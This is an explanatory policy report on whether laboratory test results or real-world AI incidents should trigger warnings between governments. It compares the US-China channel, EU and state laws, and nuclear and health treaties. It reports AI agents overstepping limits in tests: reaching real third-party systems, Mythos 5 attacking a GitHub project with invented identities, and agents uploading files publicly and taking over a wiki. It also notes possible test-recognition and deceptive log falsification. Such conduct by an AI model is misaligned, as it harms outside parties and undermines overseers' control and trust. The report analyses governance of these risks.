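# Laboratory Findings and Real-World Incidents as Triggers for AI Warnings Between States

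## What is the difference between a laboratory finding and a real-world event?

A laboratory finding is a test result that shows or suggests an AI model has a dangerous capability, when nobody outside the test has been harmed. A real-world event is something an AI system did, or a person used it to do, that affected people or systems outside a test. AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, so they often learn that a model could do serious damage before it has done any. An interstate warning is a message from one government to another about a danger that may reach it. Governments have sent such warnings about epidemics and nuclear accidents for decades, and they are now starting to build channels for warnings about AI. A rule with a harm trigger requires a warning only once harm has occurred, while a rule with a finding trigger requires one when testing shows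 a dangerous capability, whether or not harm has followed.

One laboratory finding comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced AI. In 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model completed the hardest of these, a 32-step takeover of an entire company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody lost any data, because the network was simulated. An example of a real-world event comes from late 2025, when, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, state-sponsored attackers began to run autonomous espionage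 campaigns with AI tools. One of these campaigns, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, used a model that the company already sold to the public.

Warnings about the spy campaign and the laboratory test would help another government in different ways. The campaign seems the more obvious one to share, because it had victims and the next ones may be in other countries. A warning about it comes after the first intrusions and helps defenders look for the same attackers. A warning about the test comes earlier and matters to anyone with a weakly defended network, but it can't tell them who will attack or when, and the attack may never happen.

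### How an evaluation works

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a weapon or break into networks. Testers start from a threat model, an account of who might do what damage and which part of the job the AI would make easier. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks one broad threat, a model that departs from its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting, into specific pathways to catastrophe.

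Evaluators next choose a task that can stand in for the harm, since they can't test for a bioweapon by having someone build one. In biology, they use expert-level questions, harmless laboratory procedures of similar difficulty, or trials of uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with a model's help than without it. Computer attacks are easier to imitate. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes AISI's use of capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The challenges range from basic to expert level, and because AISI has used the same ones since 2023, it could compare Mythos directly with older models. The attack simulations chain many such steps together.

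Testers then try to get the model's best performance rather than its typical performance. They supply tools and better instructions and allow many attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and a tester who stopped there would record no ability. Testers usually remove safeguards as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard for cybersecurity evaluations to run models without the cyber safeguards included in the released versions. The reasoning is that users find ways round safeguards, and a thief who copied the model could remove them. Testers also cannot assume that the model is doing its best. Anthropic lists among the limits of its own assessment the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests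 more often, than it believes.

A success in a laboratory test is stronger evidence than a failure, because it shows that the model has the ability under the test conditions, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. If the safeguards were off, the success came from a version of the model that ordinary customers will not get, and a foreign government would need to know this before deciding how worried to be.

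Finally, the developer compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which it has promised to act. The comparison is often inconclusive. A developer that cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold may treat the model as though it had (a precautionary classification). Developers also revise their thresholds. The same Anthropic report, from August 2026, records changes since the company's previous risk report to its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A message that "a threshold has been crossed" would therefore mean little to a foreign ministry without the threshold's wording and date.

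Even a clean laboratory finding is evidence only about what a model can do, while the danger also depends on who gets hold of the model and how good the defences are. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, point out that one may know that advanced systems can assist with certain cyber tasks and still have no estimate of how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across an economy.

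### The stages of a model's life

Developers train a model, test it, use it inside the company and then release it, sometimes to a few customers first. The stages overlap, since testing starts during training and continues after release. Findings and events can both arise at any stage.

| Stage | How a laboratory finding arises | How a real-world event arises |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Testers try a half-trained version and see a jump in a dangerous ability | An AI agent in training reaches an outside system, or the training data infringes someone's rights |
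| Testing | The full set of evaluations shows the ability | A supposedly sealed test environment has a live connection to the internet |
| Use inside the company | Staff notice something the evaluations missed, and a follow-up test confirms it | An agent with company access acts on outside systems, or a thief copies the model |
| Limited release | Selected customers probe the model and report back | A selected customer misuses the model |
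| General release | Researchers find new ways to draw out the ability | Criminals, spies or ordinary users do harm with the model, or it malfunctions |

Several events in 2026 fit the entries for events before release. Anthropic has described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Training a model on proprietary material can also cause harm before release by infringing copyright, whatever the model is able to do.

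Developers' internal use of AI models deserves more attention than it gets. After a closed-door session in London in December 2025 with 36 experts from 12 countries, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wrote that dangerous behaviour often first appears during internal use, which external documentation requirements do not cover. A government that waits for a public launch could therefore miss months in which a company is already using a capable model.

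Testing can produce new findings after a model is released. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). A newer version later cleared all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Each finding therefore applies to one version of a model, tested in one way on one date.

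An event can also lead to a finding. In July 2026, during another AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed to get the information it was looking for on a simulated network and turned to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code and made up identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. Anthropic then replayed the episode from a point in the record, and Kumari reports that the model launched the attack again in 83 per cent of the replays. This is a laboratory finding about what the model tends to do as much as what it can do, and Anthropic ran the replays only because of the attack outside the laboratory.

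Real-world events vary in seriousness. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a group of OpenAI's agents assigned to complete a workbook using only local files. They had trouble passing files to one another, so one of them uploaded the files to the public internet and shared a link. This was a real-world event, but it is hardly a reason to warn another state. A rule that required warnings for events but not for laboratory findings would cover this upload but not a laboratory test in which an AI took over a network.

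### Incident, hazard and near miss

The nearest thing to an international vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy countries that drafts common policy standards. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, built their definitions on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident, on their wording, is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Four kinds of harm count:

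- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard is almost the same as that of an AI incident, except that a hazard "could plausibly lead to" the listed harms. The definition gives no probability for "plausibly".

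A serious incident involves death, serious injury or similarly severe damage. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to such harm, or to a disaster that overwhelms a society's ability to cope. Most of what one state would want to tell another about dangerous capabilities falls under serious hazard, if it fits any category.

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, restate both definitions essentially unchanged, and OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) still uses them. The definitions are not binding. The 2024 text presents them as drafts and leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

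A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, like the failed attack on the GitHub project. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards because they could have led to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm event, as The Future Society notes, so the same attack counts as an incident under that definition.

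Laboratory findings, near misses and actual harm can be placed in order of how far events have progressed. With a laboratory finding, an ability exists but nothing has happened outside the test. In a near miss, something has happened outside the test but caused no harm. The OECD draws its boundary between near misses and harm. Officials who wanted to hear about near misses but not test results would draw theirs between laboratory findings and near misses. A trigger based on findings covers all three stages.

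The OECD text does not settle whether every laboratory finding is a hazard. Perset and Aranda accept that hazards can arise at any stage of a system's life, which favours counting findings. They also write that hazards are "not simply AI models in general" but include elements of a system's design, training and operating context. On a strict reading, a model that can attack networks but sits on a well-guarded computer is only a capability, and becomes a hazard once there is a plausible route from the computer to a victim. On a looser reading, the company's plan to sell the model counts as such a route. The looser reading seems better for models that a company is building in order to release, and the escapes of 2026 weaken the objection that a well-guarded computer keeps a model away from victims.

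The OECD applies its definitions to news coverage. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of articles about AI, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. If the software first labels a cluster an incident but then classes two of its three articles as hazards, the label changes to hazard. This is a reasonable way to count what the press reports, but it cannot detect test results that companies keep private, and a warning channel between states would exist largely for such results.

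### From the developer to a foreign government

A laboratory finding normally begins with the developer's own staff, who would tell the government of the country where the company is based. That government would then decide whether to tell other governments. A warning could stop at either step, because the company may not want to report or the government may not want to share. Two of the seven design questions in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) bear directly on this process: who submits and receives reports, and how far a risk must have materialised before anyone has to report it.

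Real-world events can enter the reporting chain at almost any point. A ministry, for example, can notice a break-in on its own network. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, mention state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems and came to light only through national intelligence services and investigative journalists. They also note that a developer that sees someone steal a model, or sees a credible attempt to get help with a weapon, is unlikely to see the harm that follows. A rule that waits for confirmed harm therefore puts the duty to report on someone who cannot tell when that duty applies. They support this with walkthroughs of real incidents and do not measure how often reports come late, but their point about who can see what is hard to dispute. It applies even more strongly to laboratory findings, because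 a country can discover an attack on itself but cannot learn a foreign company's test result unless someone tells it.

A government can learn of a laboratory finding without a warning from another state if it tests the model itself. Anthropic gave AISI early access to Mythos, so the British government learned what an American model could do without any message from Washington. Few countries could count on such access. The Future Society notes that institutes of this kind test unreleased models with the developers' consent, and that their designers meant them to give technical support, not to act as supervisors.

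Warning other states also differs from informing the public. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would regularly publish cases in which its models had behaved in unintended ways. The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that cases can qualify even if they harmed no one, and that the scheme covers development, testing and deployment. The company is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express. Foreign officials can read the public reports, but so can attackers, so a careful developer will leave out the details that defenders most need. Officials also have no duty to act on a blog post. A message between governments can be sent before a fix exists, include the technical details, and ask for a reply.

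Laboratory findings and real-world events both lead to warnings only if someone decides they are worth reporting. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring of 2026, and company officials knew of it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company later explained its silence by saying the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. News that an American company's agents had interfered with a German site stayed within the company, which had its own definition of an incident.

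## What do today's AI rules and channels treat as a reason to warn?

### The US-China channel

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), so the commitment rests on summaries that the two governments published separately. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council used the same words with "AI" in place of "SI" (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Each government also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, but neither defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026),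 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other.

Under the OECD's definitions, an incident has already led to harm, so a laboratory finding is at most a hazard. But the two summaries don't mention those definitions, so an official who wanted to report an alarming test result could argue that it counts as an incident.

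In a speech on 10 November at a New York gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent addressed AI incidents and testing in separate sentences (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) gives the date and place). He promised a direct channel on which each country can promptly notify the other of serious incidents connected with its superintelligence models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a Russian-language article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report based on the official text. On testing, he said he expected an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

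An exchange of best practices is about how to test, so American and Chinese officials could compare methods for measuring a model's hacking ability for years without either side disclosing its own companies' scores. If AISI's result on Claude Mythos Preview had come from an American or Chinese government laboratory, Bessent's two sentences would not have obliged that government to share it with the other. His wording also seems to limit each side to incidents with its own models. An American laboratory that found a dangerous ability in a Chinese model that anyone can download would have to tell Beijing some other way.

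The channel starts from incidents partly because of its purpose. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and asks how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A line built for that situation only has to carry a message after something has happened on somebody's network. It has little use for test scores, because nobody will mistake a test score for an attack. But a government that wants time to patch its hospitals' computers would want to see the scores.

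By mid-November the two sides had still not opened the channel. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but that it was not yet operational and senior officials mostly contacted one another directly. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described a channel with no public threshold, no named staff and no agreed response to an alert. It added that China's summary of the planned dialogue did not list pre-release testing as a topic.

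Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The one concrete result, which Bessent described to CNBC, was that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how it would work. The Chinese account included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Xi said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a threshold for the channel.

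Officials were left to work out the details. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for the 27th, eight days after the leaders met, and were preparing it within their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry confirmed in Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) that the first round, in September, had also taken place within the trade talks. Finance and trade officials can run a notification line, but they would need technical help to judge a test result. Three days before the second round, Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. So pre-release duties were still a suggestion for the agenda at that point.

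#### What should the channel cover?

With the threshold still undecided, outside specialists have offered their own. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage. His example was a hospital that has to close because an AI system has attacked its computers by accident. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided potential incidents into deliberate attacks using AI, and accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. She wanted the leaders to be told quickly about any incident that touched nuclear command systems.

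Their three answers would produce quite different channels. Chan's trigger is harm. Triolo's would also cover near misses, because an agent can enter a foreign website without damaging anything, and it would have covered several of the test escapes of 2026. Sisson's comes closest to covering laboratory findings, since unexpected behaviour during research can happen entirely inside a laboratory. But a model that takes over a simulated company network because its testers asked it to has done what they expected. On a natural reading, none of the three triggers would lead a state to warn another about that result.

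Triolo also said that each government first needs a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that existing AI safety institutes could house the technical staff. He thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information, which is a bigger worry for test results than for break-ins that the victim already knows about.

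Chinese commentary takes a similar approach. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a social media account close to China's state broadcaster, lists questions for China and the United States to answer: what counts as a major risk, which model behaviours count as serious loss of control, which incidents each side must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report. These questions concern models that escape or run out of control. But the article puts a shared scale of risk before the reporting rules, and that scale could apply to test results as easily as to escapes, so its drafters will decide, perhaps unintentionally, whether laboratory findings count.

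The closest thing the United States has to a domestic system is a voluntary accord between the Trump administration and six AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways. Under the milestones CNA lists, companies monitor themselves, and none of the milestones requires them to report an incident or a finding to the government.

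The same meeting did touch on something close to a laboratory finding. The White House said that officials and companies had repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The government had evidently assessed how serious a danger from research was. Other governments, whose banks presumably depend on much the same cryptography, could read the conclusion in a press statement.

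### The European Union

The domestic duty Triolo asks for already exists in the European Union. Several clauses of the EU's 2024 AI Act require or allow someone to raise an alarm, each at a different stage.

The longest wait comes from Article 3(49), the definition of a "serious incident". It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

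- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to the listed harms, which would have included near misses. The legislators chose to drop those words. Gomez and Machado's criticism of rules that wait for confirmed harm applies directly to the resulting narrower version.

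Two reporting duties depend on this definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days, or within 10 days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of infrastructure. An amending regulation of July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, so this duty has little practical effect yet. Article 55, which matters more here, requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

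The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, turns "undue delay" into deadlines. A company that signs it must send a first report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved:

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
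| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The five-day category stretches the idea of an incident a little, because a company must report a stolen model even if the theft hasn't hurt anyone yet. The theft is still a real-world event, since the model is now outside the company. If a model tried and failed to copy itself out of a sealed test environment, the signatory would most likely treat that as a test result and leave it out of its incident reports.

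Laboratory findings reach the AI Office in a separate document, the Safety and Security Model Report. The Code requires signatories to submit this report, which sets out their evaluations and risk analysis, by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may be up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report. The AI Office therefore learns of a dangerous capability at the time of the deployment decision, even if no harm has occurred. The Code does not provide for the AI Office to pass these reports to the member states, whereas Article 55 names national authorities as possible recipients of incident reports.

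Article 90 of the Act is the clause most like a finding trigger. It allows the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the Commission, to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". No harm needs to have occurred. The Act's definition of systemic risk likewise includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects as well as actual ones. The panel can also send an alert if it suspects that a model is capable enough to belong in the systemic-risk category.

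Before the Commission responds to an alert by demanding documents or testing the model itself, it must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which every member state has a representative. A test result known to a group of scientists could in this way reach 27 governments. The clause has applied since August 2026. It has two weaknesses as a warning rule. The panel "may" send an alert but has no duty to, and it can act only on what it knows. For an unpublished result, that depends on the developer or on the Commission asking on the panel's behalf.

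Articles 79 and 82 of the EU AI Act require member states to warn one another about some dangerous AI systems. Under Article 79, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the authority finds that the system breaks the rules and that the problem extends beyond its own territory, it must inform the Commission and the other member states of the results without undue delay. Article 82 also requires states to be told immediately about a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. EU product law defines a risky product by its potential to do harm, so both duties can apply before anyone is injured. These clauses are based on product recall rules, which suit a faulty toy or medical device that an inspector can take off a shelf. They were not designed for a frontier model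 whose danger shows up in a hacking test.

Article 2(8) limits all of these provisions. It exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model or system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exemption could decide whether the provisions cover a finding made months before release. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 reduce its effect for the biggest models by treating a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk criteria. That notice mostly depends on how much computing power the training used, so the Commission learns from it that a powerful model is coming but not what the model can do.

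### California and New York

Most leading American AI developers are based in California, so a state law there covers companies that no federal reporting statute does. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models (trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

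The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them need a victim:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury

The remaining kind, which needs none, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. But it applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". No other provision discussed here explicitly excludes a laboratory finding.

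The exclusion is easy to defend. To see whether a model will lie, safety researchers build situations that tempt it to, and a law that required companies to report each lie within 15 days would send the state more reports than it could handle and give companies a reason to run fewer such tests. But under the exclusion, a company can learn from a well-designed test that its model will deceive it and not have to file an incident report with the state.

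The scope of the exclusion depends on the words "this behavior". Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skill, and the model falsifies the logs the developer uses to monitor it. The developer designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception, so on a literal reading it has to report the falsified logs if they show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The clause covers only deception of the developer, so it does not apply to Mythos 5 inventing identities to pressure a GitHub maintainer. A model that only breaks into a simulated network deceives nobody, and this finding, the most worrying kind in cyber, is outside all four definitions.

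Laboratory findings can still reach the government indirectly, through risk reports. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the *internal* use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The quarterly summary is required even if no harm or incident has occurred, and it covers the stage that The Future Society's experts thought outside documentation misses. However, a dangerous result in the first week of a quarter could go unreported until the last.

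California has no foreign ministry, so a warning to another country would have to go through the federal government. SB 53 allows the state to send incident reports to federal officials after weighing trade secrets and national security, but it does not require those officials to tell anyone else.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider trigger than California's. A theft of model weights, a serious failure of controls or a model acting on its own initiative would have counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one was injured. An ordinary capability score would not have counted, because something still had to go wrong, but many near misses would have, including some during tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December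 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the 2026 amendments brought its definitions close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

In both Brussels and Albany, an early draft covered near misses, and the final text was narrower. Companies had lobbied for narrower rules in both places, and officials also had reason to want fewer reports, because reading them takes time.

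### The Council of Europe's convention

The text that comes closest to covering laboratory findings is a human rights treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Under Article 25(2), the parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about aspects of AI that may have significant effects on human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including "risks and effects that have arisen in research contexts".

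Those words seem to include a laboratory finding. "Risks" appears beside "effects", so a risk counts before it has had any effect, and a developer's test is a research context on any ordinary reading. Article 3 supports this interpretation. Like the EU's AI Act, it exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, but the exemption is "without prejudice to" Article 25(2). The drafters released laboratories from most of the convention's duties but kept the exchange of information about what laboratories discover.

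The article is also weak as a warning rule. The words "as appropriate" let each government decide what to share and when, and the article sets no deadline, threshold or contact point. The information must bear on human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A finding that a model can help make a pathogen clearly qualifies because it bears on the right to life, but a finding that a model is good at stealing commercial secrets qualifies less clearly. States may also exclude activities that protect their national security interests, and a government could apply that exemption to most findings about weapons or hacking.

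By the end of 2025, the convention also had too few ratifications to enter into force. It needs five, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU have signed it, but China has not, so even in force it would not link the United States and China, which build most of the leading models.

### The clauses side by side

| Clause | What triggers it | Does a finding without harm count? | Status |
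|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | "Serious incidents", in Bessent's words; no published threshold | Probably not; testing methods belong to a separate exchange | Agreed September 2026; not operational in mid-November |
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(49), 55 and 73 | An incident or malfunction that leads to a listed harm | No | Article 55 applies; the high-risk rules behind Article 73 are postponed |
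| EU Code of Practice, incident reports | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | No, though a breach need not have hurt anyone | Voluntary; in use |
| EU Code of Practice, Model Report | Putting a model on the market | Yes, but the report goes to the AI Office only | Voluntary; in use |
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level | Yes, if the panel chooses to send an alert | Applies since August 2026 |
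| EU AI Act, Articles 79 and 82 | A national authority's evaluation shows that a system is risky | Yes, for systems on the market | Article 79 applies since August 2026; Article 82 depends on the postponed high-risk rules |
| California SB 53, incident reports | Death, injury or other harm, or a model deceiving its developer | Only deception, and only outside a test designed to elicit it | In force since January 2026 |
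| California SB 53, internal-use summaries | The calendar, normally every three months | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's incident definition, with 72 hours to report | Mostly no | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 25(2) | Information about significant effects or risks, including those from research | Yes, "as appropriate" | Not in force at the end of 2025 |

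## How do older warning systems treat a danger found before it does harm?

Diplomats and regulators had to choose between harm triggers and finding triggers long before anyone tested an AI model for hacking skill. For nuclear power, an accident triggers a warning even if nobody has been injured. For epidemics, the trigger is an unusual event, which officials then assess with a short list of questions. Under a few rules, knowing of a danger is enough to require a warning. A state that knows of a minefield off its coast must warn ships before one hits a mine, and an American drug company must tell its regulator about alarming results in rats. These rules most resemble a finding trigger, though the strictest of them operate inside a single country.

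### Nuclear accidents

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Two days later, instruments at a Swedish power station alerted workers to the fallout, and Moscow announced an accident only after that. Five months after the explosion, states adopted a treaty to prevent another late warning. It entered into force on 27 October 1986, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's summary, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

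In the text reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), Article 1 sets three conditions for the duty to warn:

- an accident involves a facility or activity on the treaty's list, which includes reactors, waste sites, fuel transport and the medical or industrial use of radioisotopes
- a release of radioactive material from it "occurs or is likely to occur"
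- the release has crossed a border or may cross one, and could matter to another state's radiological safety

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a warning even when a release of radioactive material is only "likely to occur". If operators lose control of a reactor's cooling and expect a release by evening, their government must warn its neighbours "forthwith", although nothing has left the building, and give the nature, time and place of the accident. Under Article 5, it must then supply fuller data, including the assumed cause, the weather forecast and the predicted spread of the material. It owes these data only "as then available", so it can't delay the warning until it has finished an investigation. Each party must also keep a contact point open at all hours.

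The convention's duty to notify applies only to accidents, and a dangerous property found in a test is not an accident. In 1983 engineers running start-up tests at the Soviet Ignalina plant, in what is now Lithuania, found that inserting the control rods to shut down the reactor could briefly raise its power. Chernobyl's reactors shared the design. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA, described these tests in its 1992 report on Chernobyl and counted the flaw among the causes of the disaster. If the convention had existed in 1983, it would not have required the Soviet Union to report the Ignalina result. Even the optional notice in Article 3 covers only "nuclear accidents other than those specified in article 1".

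Several of the AI cases of 2026 fit this pattern well. When Anthropic's Claude models reached real companies' systems during tests, something had gone wrong at an identifiable place, and people abroad might have been harmed. A treaty copied from the nuclear convention could require a warning in such cases. It would not cover the British result on Claude Mythos Preview, which is more like the test at Ignalina.

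The word "likely" is also harder to apply to AI. Engineers have grounds for calling a radioactive release likely because they know roughly how much radioactive material a core contains and what happens to it without cooling, but nobody has comparable grounds for predicting an AI agent's escape. The convention can also direct warnings to the states that may be "physically affected" because wind and water determine which those are, whereas a model that works over the internet might affect any state.

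### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, have a much looser trigger. The current text, published by the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), defines an event to include "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", so an event can qualify before anyone is ill. Each state must assess events in its territory with a decision instrument in Annex 2 and notify the WHO of any that may become an emergency of international concern.

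Four diseases skip most of the deliberation, because the annex treats a case of any of them as unusual and potentially serious by definition:

- smallpox
- polio caused by a wild-type virus
- human influenza caused by a new subtype
- severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)

Officials must put a second group, including cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, through the annex's questions every time. They must do the same with any other event of potential international concern, even if they don't know its cause. There are four questions:

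1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A state must notify if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. Otherwise, it holds off and reassesses when it knows more. Under the annex's non-binding examples, an event is serious if it poses a significant risk "even if no or very few human cases have yet been identified".

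The International Health Regulations give a state 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event, then 24 hours to notify WHO if the event meets the criteria, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*. Officials have time to check an early report, but a government can't avoid notifying by prolonging the assessment. The AI rules in Europe and California set only one deadline, counted from when the company learns of or discovers the incident.

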